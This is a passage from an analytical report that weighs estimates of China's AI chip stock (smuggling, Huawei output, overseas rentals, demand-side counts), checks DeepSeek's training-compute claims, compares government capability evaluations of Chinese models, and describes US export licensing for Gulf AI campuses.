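| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
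| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The legal imports are the best documented, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. About 1.5 million of the chips were H20s, which made up three-quarters of the legal imports by number but under half by computing power.

Zakaria appears to have calculated the range for the total by separately adding up the four low ends and the four high ends, which gives 1.75–4.8 million and matches his figures. That range would be right only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors were independent, the 90% range would be roughly 2.2–4.0 million. The true range could lie in between. Someone who underestimates smuggling because it is secret may underestimate secret rentals for the same reason, but a company that can rent enough chips needs fewer smuggled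 ones.

The count also ignores chips that have burned out, which would lower the total.

### How a simulation estimates smuggling

Zakaria used a Monte Carlo simulation for smuggled and rented chips, which is a way of calculating with numbers that nobody knows exactly. The analyst gives each unknown number a range and decides how likely the values within it are. A computer then picks a random value for each one, does the arithmetic and records the answer. Zakaria's program repeated this 200,000 times. The median is the middle answer, and the 90% range leaves out the highest 5% and the lowest 5% of answers.

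A reader can roughly follow one such calculation by hand in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It assumes that between 38 and 150 sellers in China dealt in smuggled chips in 2024, and that each handled between 204 and 12,000 chips that year. Because the ends of each range are so far apart, a sensible middle value is the square root of their product. This gives about 75 sellers with 1,560 chips each, or 118,000 chips in total. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, so dividing by 0.82 to include the rest gives about 144,000.

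The simulation is mainly useful for showing how uncertain the total is. The total would be under 8,000 chips with the fewest sellers and smallest volumes, and 1.8 million with the most sellers and largest volumes. Both extremes are unlikely, and the simulation estimates how unlikely, but it can't test whether the ranges assumed for sellers and volumes are right.

The results are sensitive to new evidence, even from a single criminal case. Zakaria's simulation first gave a median of 240,000 H100e smuggled in 2025. After American prosecutors accused people at Supermicro, a server maker, of a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to China, Zakaria raised the lower bound on smuggling, and the median rose by 30% to 312,000.

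The indictment does not make clear how much of the diverted hardware reached China. According to Epoch AI, it explicitly states only that $510 million worth of servers did, although other passages suggest that at least half of the diverted chips did.

### Epoch AI's higher estimate

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Zakaria's central estimate is a third lower, though the two ranges overlap almost completely.

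Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. The first starts from chips that left the legal supply chain. Court cases and news investigations describe about 282,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. Almost 90% of this comes from two cases, with about 141,000 H100e from Supermicro and 111,000 from Megaspeed, the company linked to the Blackwell rack in Shanghai. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the missing chips may not have gone to China, so Epoch AI discounts these cases before estimating how many others escaped notice.

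That last step is largely a guess. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about 25% of smuggling, with a range of 10–80%. It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chip smuggling. The result is a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

The other estimate starts from the sellers in China and gives 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random samples from each, which produced a narrower range than either had alone. That would be justified if the estimates were independent, but they share some cases, and Epoch AI can't tell how much the other cases overlap. The real uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the published range.

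Much of the disagreement between Epoch AI and Zakaria is about the type of chip. For 2024, Zakaria took a median estimate of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and counted each as one H100. Epoch AI points out that about a third of the chips in the CNAS estimate were older A100s, so the total was worth about 103,000 H100e. For 2025, the assumed mix of chips raises Epoch AI's estimate relative to Zakaria's. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the smuggled chips were Blackwells, which count for roughly 2.5 H100s each, while Zakaria assumed fewer.

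Trade statistics provide some independent evidence of large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. This isn't proof, because customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, but such a large gap makes very low estimates of smuggling hard to believe.

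### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei accounts for over three-quarters of the Chinese-designed computing power in Zakaria's count. He used Epoch AI data that gave about 600,000 of Huawei's older 910B chips and 650,000 of its 910Cs. The newer Epoch AI estimate that Cottier and Bye used for Horinger is 907,000 of the 910Cs by the end of March 2026.

The newer figure is 257,000 910Cs higher than the earlier one, probably in part because it covers an extra quarter. ChinaTalk expects Huawei to make 300,000–600,000 910Cs in 2026, and at that rate a quarter would add only 75,000–150,000. Either the earlier count was too low or Huawei is producing faster than ChinaTalk expects. With the newer figure, the total for Chinese companies rises from 904,000 to about 1.1 million H100e, the top of Zakaria's range.

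Projecting this output forward would be risky. According to ChinaTalk, much of Huawei's production still uses dies (the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits) that Huawei stockpiled from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC before the controls tightened. When the stockpile runs out, production will depend on how many dies Chinese factories can make. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which for the 910C comes from abroad.

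Sources also disagree about how much computing power each chip provides. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China by rated speed, but warns that real performance may differ. Zakaria counts a 910C as 0.77 of an H100. The later ChinaTalk article, however, describes the 910C as slightly worse for training than the H20, which counts as only 0.15 of an H100. If so, the 650,000 910Cs would equal under 100,000 H100e for training instead of 499,000. DeepSeek's result of about 60% suggests that the higher figure is much closer, although its tests don't show how thousands of the chips perform together.

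### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips are the largest and least certain item in Zakaria's count. American rules generally still let Chinese companies use restricted chips remotely in someone else's data centre. Zakaria's simulation adds up the likely capacities of known sites, the most important being a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, then multiplies the total to account for undiscovered rentals. He asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would say.

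King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to set limits on that amount. For the upper limit, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100e of American chips sold from 2022 to 2025 and removes sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which leaves 16 million. Subtracting the compute set aside for leading American AI labs leaves 11 million, and sorting through Nvidia's unidentified customers reduces that to about 9 million.

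King's lower limit is 670,000 H100e, the sum of the rentals that journalists and companies have reported. The upper limit of 9 million is 13 times as high, but it is less realistic because Chinese companies would have to rent every chip on the market to reach it. King thinks the truth is probably close to 670,000, provided the reports are accurate. That figure may be too low because some rentals must have gone unreported, or too high because some of the reported capacity may not be running yet. Zakaria's figure of about a million seems reasonable, but half or twice that would also fit the evidence.

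Whether rented chips should count towards China's total depends partly on what Chinese companies can do with them. Chips that train a model together need fast links to each other, and a cluster in Johor has those. Engineers in Beijing can operate it remotely. Latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, would be a serious problem only if a company tried to train one model on chips in both China and Malaysia. It is therefore not a convincing reason for Zakaria's doubt that Chinese companies can use overseas chips for large-scale training.

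The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they accessed remotely. It also suggests that Chinese firms prefer these sites to American ones because the US government can collect intelligence more easily in the United States. If this is right, some of the most useful computing available to Chinese developers is outside China and missing from the ministry's total.

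### Comparing the count with the ministry's figure

Without the rented chips, Zakaria's count is 1.8 million H100e inside China. The ministry's total for March 2026 equals 1.9 million H100s. The units are close enough to compare because the main chips have about the same speed relative to an H100 at 16-bit and 8-bit precision. The exceptions are chips without an 8-bit mode. Epoch AI uses their 16-bit speed instead, so they count for half as much at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit.

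The close match between Zakaria's count and the official total may well be luck. His ranges allow for anything from 1.1 million to 3.0 million H100e inside China, and every official total since December 2025 falls within that span. The closeness of the match also depends on the date used. Most of his data ended in 2025, and his count is 13% above the ministry's total of 1.6 million for that December but 4% below its total three months later.

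The two figures may not cover the same chips either. Operators might leave smuggled chips out of their reports, and without those chips Zakaria's count falls to under 1.4 million. The ministry also seems to count only equipment in use, while Zakaria counts everything companies have obtained, including chips still in boxes.

With Epoch AI's newer figures for smuggling and for Huawei's 910C, the estimated total inside China rises to 2.2 million H100e by about March 2026, which is 17% above the ministry's figure and a worse match than the earlier estimate. The comparison is still useful evidence that the official total isn't wildly inflated, because if China had only half the compute it announced, the outside estimates of smuggling and Huawei's production would both have to be far too high.

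### Counting the work the chips must do

Nick Corvino made a demand-side count for the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. He estimated how much computing China's AI services and training runs use, then worked backwards to the number of chips:

| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Chips running AI services at an average moment | Sum of services | 237,000 |
| Chips needed for those services, allowing for quiet periods | 237,000 ÷ 55% | 431,000 |
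| Chips needed for training | 298 million H100e-hours ÷ 2,336 hours | 128,000 |
| Minimum number of chips | 431,000 + 128,000 | 558,000 |
| Total stock of chips | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million |

The 2,336 hours come from assuming that training clusters run for four months of the year at 80% utilisation. The final 20% figure is whole-fleet utilisation, which Corvino defines as the share of all chips China has ever bought that are in use at a given moment.

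Some of the inputs are based on decent evidence. Casual chatbot use, for example, adds little to the total, since 300 million occasional users need only about 1,000 H100e. Other inputs are little more than guesses. Corvino assigns 50,000 H100e to Chinese businesses, the largest group of users. He gets this figure by estimating American demand from OpenAI's published customer numbers and assuming that China has 40% as much. He assigns another 45,000 to surveillance, military and industrial systems, and says he trusts this figure least.

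But the result depends most on the last step, which assumes what share of the fleet is active. The same 558,000 chips imply a total of 5.6 million H100e if only 10% of the fleet is active, and 1.9 million if 30% is. Corvino chose 20% based on conversations and the range that others had suggested.

There is little evidence on how much of this compute is actually used. TMTPost estimated that about a third of available chip-hours were used in early 2024, which would reduce Corvino's total to 1.7 million. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025), a state research institute, says that use varies widely between centres and singles out those led by local governments and state-owned companies as needing improvement. A single national percentage may therefore hide busy private clusters and nearly idle public ones.

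Corvino also seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 chips already include spare capacity for quiet hours and for the eight months when training clusters are idle. On average, only about 271,000 H100e would be active, with 237,000 running services and 34,000 training models. Under his own definition of whole-fleet utilisation, he should have divided this average, rather than the 558,000, by 20%, which gives 1.4 million H100e. A fleet of 2.8 million would have under 10% of its chips active, slightly below the range he considered plausible.

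### How much the match between the counts proves

ChinaTalk's two authors worked separately and compared their numbers only at the end, so neither adjusted his answer to fit the other's. Their estimates agreed at 2.8 million, which they took as a sign that they might be on the right track, though they acknowledged that their errors could have cancelled out by chance.

The match between Corvino's estimate and Zakaria's 2.8 million is weak evidence. Suppose Corvino's method could show only that the total lay between 1.9 and 5.6 million, with every value equally likely on a logarithmic scale. His estimate would still fall within 5% of Zakaria's about one time in eleven. And if Corvino had chosen 25% instead of 20%, which would have been just as defensible, he would have got 2.2 million, and the two estimates would not have matched.

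The two totals also cover different sets of chips. Zakaria's includes a million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad. Corvino's final step converts the number of chips needed into the number China has ever bought, and rented chips don't belong in that number because a customer paying by the hour has little reason to leave four out of five idle. Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside China would be the fairer comparison. Corvino's corrected figure of 1.4 million is not far from it, though with this much uncertainty that could be luck.

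The demand-side count is more useful as a rough minimum. If Corvino's workload estimates are about right, China needs several hundred thousand H100e just to run its publicly visible AI services. This is far below the other estimates, but it doesn't rely on customs records, court cases or official statistics.

Growth in the use of AI is a poor guide to how many chips a country has, because more efficient models and busier chips can meet a lot of new demand without new hardware. Corvino calculated that if demand for AI services grew fivefold in 2026, as global use had been doing each year, China would need about 11 million H100e by the end of the year. The official total for September was equivalent to 2.6 million, only 63% more than in December.

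### A proposed cap on China's total

The uncertainty has already mattered for American policy. According to ChinaTalk, in December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, proposed export rules that would keep China's total AI compute below 10% of American capacity. By King's figures, the main American cloud companies have about 16 million H100e. If we take that as total American capacity, the cap would have been around 1.6 million H100e.

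On Zakaria's ranges, China could have been anywhere from a third below that cap to almost double it. His central estimate is that the chips inside China amount to 11% of the American total, or 18% with rented chips included. King projects that in 2026 China will own less than 5% of what America owns. Officials applying such a rule would have had to choose between these estimates before deciding whether to allow any sale.

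Moolenaar's later bill, the SCALE Act, drops the national total. It would allow exports only of chips that perform at most 10% better than the best chips China can make at scale. Officials would still have to judge what "at scale" means for Huawei, but they could test a chip's performance without knowing how many chips China has.

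## DeepSeek and the step from hardware to capability

When a developer releases its models, outsiders can test them directly instead of inferring their capabilities from the developer's chips. DeepSeek is a useful case for comparing the two approaches. Anyone can download its models, and it has published detailed reports on how it trained them, but outsiders still argue about how many chips it has.

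DeepSeek is a private company that Liang Wenfeng set up in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund he co-founded. Its reported ties to the state fall short of ownership. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that China deliberately promotes open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and backs them with state policy and capital. That finding is about the industry as a whole, and state support would not by itself make DeepSeek's chips state property.

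### Checking the claim about V3

In December 2024 DeepSeek announced V3, a model it described as comparable to the leading American ones. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips but the same 16-bit speed. At $2 per GPU-hour, training cost $5.6 million, a figure many people found hard to believe.

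Outsiders can check the claim by counting the operations that the training required:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and four more when training corrects the model's errors. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

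6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The main stage of training took 2.664 million of the GPU-hours, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Each chip therefore performed about 343 trillion operations per second, or 35% of its 16-bit peak. Large training runs usually reach 30–50%, so the claim is plausible.

DeepSeek did much of the calculation with 8-bit numbers, for which the chips' peak speed is twice as high. Measured against that peak, utilisation was only 17%. If DeepSeek had greatly understated its GPU-hours, the chips would appear to have worked impossibly fast, so low utilisation is no reason to suspect that it hid chip time. At 50% of the 8-bit peak, the same training would have taken 920,000 GPU-hours, about a third of what DeepSeek reported.

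The check can't prove the number is true. In his demand-side count for ChinaTalk, Corvino multiplied DeepSeek's hours by 1.5 because he thinks Chinese developers have reason to understate their computing, both to seem efficient and to avoid attention from American export officials. That would lower the 16-bit utilisation to 23%, which is poor but possible. But he gives no direct evidence of underreporting. Outsiders can confirm the number of parameters from the published model, but they have to trust DeepSeek on the number of tokens.

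*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 11 times as many GPU-hours (30.84 million, on H100s) and performed about as well or worse. Most of the difference arises because Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. DeepSeek could therefore have achieved its low total without using its chips unusually efficiently.

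### The rest of DeepSeek's chips

The 2.788 million hours cover only the final training of V3. DeepSeek says they exclude "prior research and ablation experiments", the smaller runs in which researchers change or remove one part of a design to see the effect. They also exclude the training of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, although V3 learned some of its reasoning from one of them. DeepSeek says it did not have to go back and repeat any of the final run, so any failed runs would have come earlier and would not be in the total.

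In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, made up of roughly 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. DeepSeek's figure for V3 counts the chips used for a single training run, while SemiAnalysis's estimate covers the whole fleet, which also has to run experiments and serve users. The two figures are consistent, since DeepSeek could have trained V3 on 4% of the fleet, but some readers took the estimate as evidence that DeepSeek had lied about V3.

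The fleet is also less powerful than 50,000 H100s. If an H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, the fleet comes to about 24,500 H100e. DeepSeek's report would help with an agreement that limited individual training runs, where the 2,048 chips matter, but not with one that limited national totals, where the whole fleet matters.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger of the company's two V4 models uses 49 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The same formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3.

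The true figure is probably higher, because the formula leaves out some of the computing DeepSeek did. Training V4 was unstable, and DeepSeek sometimes had to return to an earlier point and repeat work. After the main training, it also trained separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then combined them into one. The extra compute could matter legally, because the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, only 3% more than the estimate.

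DeepSeek's V4 abstract omits the GPU-hours that the V3 abstract gave, and the description of the training setup covers tokens, batch sizes and learning rates but not the number of chips. Without the hours, outsiders can't work out the size of the cluster. If DeepSeek's chips were as productive as they had been for V3, the run would have taken about 7.9 million H800-hours, which could mean 2,048 chips for over five months or 10,000 chips for under five weeks.

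The type of chip is also in doubt. DeepSeek probably trained V4 mostly on Nvidia chips, but the evidence is circumstantial. The company says it tested one technique, which lets chips calculate while they exchange data, on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, but that doesn't establish which hardware trained the model. The code it released for the technique is for Nvidia chips, and so is some of the other code it describes, but developers may write code for one chip and train on another. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman noted that DeepSeek had so far trained its models on Nvidia chips and that rumours of a Huawei-trained successor were unconfirmed. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported that DeepSeek was moving to Huawei's Ascend chips.

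### TeleChat, a state-owned comparison

China Telecom, which the central government controls, has published more about its training hardware than DeepSeek did in its description of V4's training setup. It trained an early TeleChat model on 640 Nvidia A100s, according to the *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025). For later models, it used up to about 8,000 Huawei Ascend chips at a Shanghai centre run by its cloud business. The report gives the cluster's product name, the number of chips per server and the network speed.

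*Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the next generation, which China Telecom and Huawei engineers trained entirely on Ascend chips. The largest model has 1.1 trillion parameters and ran on 8,192 chips. The Shanghai cluster's product name, Atlas 900 A2, suggests that it uses the Ascend 910B. If TeleChat3 used the same type, its 8,192 chips together matched the 16-bit speed of about 3,100 H100s.

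Liu and colleagues list the model's dimensions, so outsiders can estimate how many parameters it uses per token. In each of 61 layers, a token passes through nine small sub-networks of about 47 million parameters each, which makes 26 billion in total. The parameters shared by all tokens add about 11 billion, bringing the total to 37 billion, the same as V3. So if China Telecom had trained this model on as much text as DeepSeek used for V3, the training would have needed the same 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At 30% utilisation, 8,192 of the 910Bs could do that in about six weeks. Huawei clusters have often done worse than 30%, but even at 15% the training would take only about three months.

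State ownership did not prevent this disclosure. The chips are Chinese, as with LineShine, so publicity carries less risk, and Huawei has a product to advertise. But both reports describe clusters used for particular models, so they don't show how many chips China Telecom has in total.

### Testing the models directly

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models against American ones. CAISI (2026) found that V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated but about eight months behind the frontier. The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. Two of the benchmarks used non-public questions, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

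CAISI combined the results using a method from school exams, fitting an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task to the pattern of right and wrong answers. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and every 200 points of extra ability roughly triple the odds of success. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about three-quarters of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

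DeepSeek itself estimates a smaller gap, with V4 three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's results, so the disagreement seems to come mainly from the choice of tests. V4 almost matched the American models in mathematics but scored only 44% on CAISI's private programming test, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes its estimate more convincing than DeepSeek's.

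The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It also disputes CAISI's view that the gap is widening, because an independent index by the firm Artificial Analysis shows it roughly steady. This objection to the trend is fair, but it casts less doubt on CAISI's finding about V4 itself.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. It also had them attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

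On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched American models released four months earlier, and V4 matched one released five months earlier. On the simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4 lagged by more than seven months on long attacks, because it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was behind the frontier even when it came out. UK AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

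Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its earlier estimate was three months. Both estimates cover models from any country, though many of the leading ones are Chinese.

| Source | Models tested | Lag (months) | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
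| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4 | 3–6 | Reasoning |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models of 2026 | 4 | Many benchmarks combined |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 | 4–7 | Cyber skills |
| CAISI | V4 | 8 | Five fields, with some private tests |

Part of this spread arises because scores are hard to convert into months. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5, released eight months earlier, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.5. The margins of error are wide enough that K2.6 could be equal to either.

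The choice of benchmark can also bias the result. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. On the other hand, testers who run Chinese models through outside companies may underestimate them. CAISI avoided that problem by running V4 itself with DeepSeek's recommended settings. The best estimate is therefore probably that V4 lags by eight months in general ability, and that the leading open models lag by four to seven months in cyber skills.

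### What tests can't replace

Outsiders can only test models they have access to. A Chinese company could keep its best model for its own researchers, and the Chinese army could train one in secret. If outsiders know that a cluster exists, they at least know that such a model is possible.

Tests also become outdated quickly. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open model that AISI had tested. On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack once in ten tries. The leading American models still averaged 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AISI had warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would soon match the large jumps that American models made that April. An estimate of how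 much compute Chinese developers have would help answer that question but wouldn't settle it.

The biggest omission is scale. A test shows what one copy of a model can do, but the number of copies depends on the chips available to run them. UK AISI calculated that one attempt at the simulated attack with V4 cost $1.19 at DeepSeek's advertised prices. That would pay for about 0.6 chip-hours at $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for V3. If DeepSeek's prices cover its computing costs, the owner of 10,000 such chips could make about 17,000 attempts an hour.

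More attempts can make up for a weaker model. If Kimi K3 really has a 10% chance of completing the attack each time and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts would give it a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulation has no defenders, whereas a real network might have some who would notice the early failures. But when the task is searching software for flaws, a failed attempt matters little, so a state with many chips could get much more from the same model than a state with few.

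### Whether compute still predicts capability

V3 persuaded many people that clever engineering could replace chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* argues that algorithms would keep improving even if computing power stopped growing, so controls on hardware can't completely stop progress. Epoch AI has estimates that support this:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
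| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the training compute, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points above GPT-4 with a fifth of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI grades the compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as "speculative", so each could be wrong by a factor of 31, and Kimi K2.5 may even have used more compute than GPT-5. Estimation error is less likely to explain the gap between GPT-4 and the recent Chinese models, which scored much higher with less compute.

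Some of the efficiency may come from using American models. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress comes from extracting these models' capabilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If so, part of the compute behind a Chinese model was used to train the American model it learned from. The Chinese developer would need less compute to follow the frontier than to advance it, and its training compute would be a poor guide to how closely it can follow.

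Even with DeepSeek's efficiency gains, its chief executive said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" and that money never had been. A developer needs chips to test the ideas that later make training more efficient. Corvino's estimate of Chinese demand includes about 50 million H100e-hours a year for research beyond production runs, roughly 18 times the hours that DeepSeek reported for V3. His number is a rough guess, but it shows why the cost of one successful run is a poor measure of the resources needed to develop the training method.

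Chip supply also limits how quickly companies can release models and how many people can use them. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports that compute shortages are holding back Chinese AI, and cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as China's whole AI industry. Ahmed reports that restrictions on renting chips have delayed Zhipu's models, and warns that Chinese developers could fall up to nine months behind. These accounts fit Blablová and Rahman's view that scarce chips make frontier work more expensive but not impossible.

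Efficiency gains also help whoever has the most chips, since an American laboratory that copies DeepSeek's methods can apply them on a larger cluster. Training compute is therefore now a better guide to the scale on which a country can use and improve its models than to the ability of a single model. Each gain in efficiency would weaken a fixed limit on training runs. A limit set in 2023 at GPT-4's level would have allowed every Chinese model in the table.

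## Gulf campuses that must report to obtain American chips

The largest AI campuses in the Gulf depend on chips from American companies, and their builders have had to give the American government information to get them. The government can therefore learn things about these sites that it has to estimate for sites in China, but it publishes very little of what it learns.

Both main builders are state-linked. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national-security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and brother of its president, controls G42, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. G42's investors include Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN is state-owned. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals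 to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the kingdom's Public Investment Fund has held 51% and the national oil company Aramco 49% since 1 November 2026.

### Planned power and ordered chips

The UAE's main project is a 5-gigawatt campus that it announced with the United States in May 2025. Stargate UAE accounts for 1 gigawatt of the campus, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

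HUMAIN has given more detail about its chips. The figures below come from Arab News and EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026):

| HUMAIN's plans | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| About 6,000 Blackwell chips, from late 2026 | 14 |
| About 21,000 Vera Rubin chips (the next generation), from mid-2027 | 70 |
| Data centre under construction at Oxagon, on the Red Sea | 100 |
| Whole first phase at Oxagon | 360 |
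| Grid connection included in a November 2026 financing deal | 1,000 |
| Company target for 2027 | 1,700 |
| Company target for 2030 | 3,000 |

The 27,000 chips would use 5% of the capacity that HUMAIN wants in 2027. As in Xinjiang, the plans far exceed the hardware. Someone who measured the new grid connection from a satellite image, as Epoch AI measures substations, could overestimate the computing power many times over.

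The company has named the chips, so an outsider can convert megawatts to chips without guessing the model. Its figures imply about 2,300 watts for each Blackwell and 3,300 for each Vera Rubin. If a Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, the first 14 megawatts would power the equivalent of about 15,000 H100s.

### What Washington has approved

An October 2023 rule first required American licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE (Mondaq, *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules*, 2023). Officials would normally approve a sale to either country unless the buyer's parent company was in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

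In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and HUMAIN each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 Blackwell chips, provided they met its security and reporting requirements. That is about 87,500 H100e per company, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's operating buildings at Horinger. But at HUMAIN's 2,300 watts per chip, 35,000 chips would draw only about 80 megawatts, or 8% of Stargate UAE's power capacity.

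The UAE got much better terms in July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. The rule sets no limit on the number of chips and doesn't require G42 to report how it uses them. UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, can also buy chips without a licence, but other state-owned companies still need one. The armed forces' clusters would probably be the hardest for outsiders to see.

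G42's exemption ends on 6 April 2027 unless the company becomes American or the Commerce Department renews its approval. The rule doesn't define what becoming American would involve. EnterpriseAM asked whether registering in an American state would be enough or whether G42 would have to sell a majority stake. Export-control specialists couldn't tell, and the department didn't reply.

HUMAIN has no such exemption. Saudi Arabia still needs American approval for its chips, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 put the licence requirement for its group of countries back on a firm legal footing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes that rule. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

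### What officials learn and what they publish

Officials learn from a licence application which chips a buyer wants, how many, and who will use them. BIS expects the July rule to reduce applications by about 50 a year, so it has given up some of this information about the UAE.

G42 has offered a partial replacement. In February 2026 it announced plans to develop an "assurance framework" for its American chips. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that the framework would use cryptographic tracking and checks on users, and could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was misusing G42's clusters. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) quotes him describing it as a voluntary pilot. That is much weaker than a licence condition, because G42 could presumably change or abandon it without breaking the law.

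| | How Washington can find out | What the public can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Licence applications, where it still requires them | The 2025 maximum and whatever the companies announce |
| Location | G42's tracking system, if it works as planned | The main campuses, but not where every chip is |
| Customers | Checks by G42 and by chip suppliers | Some names |
| Diversion to China | Tracking, and an American export control officer in the UAE | General assurances |

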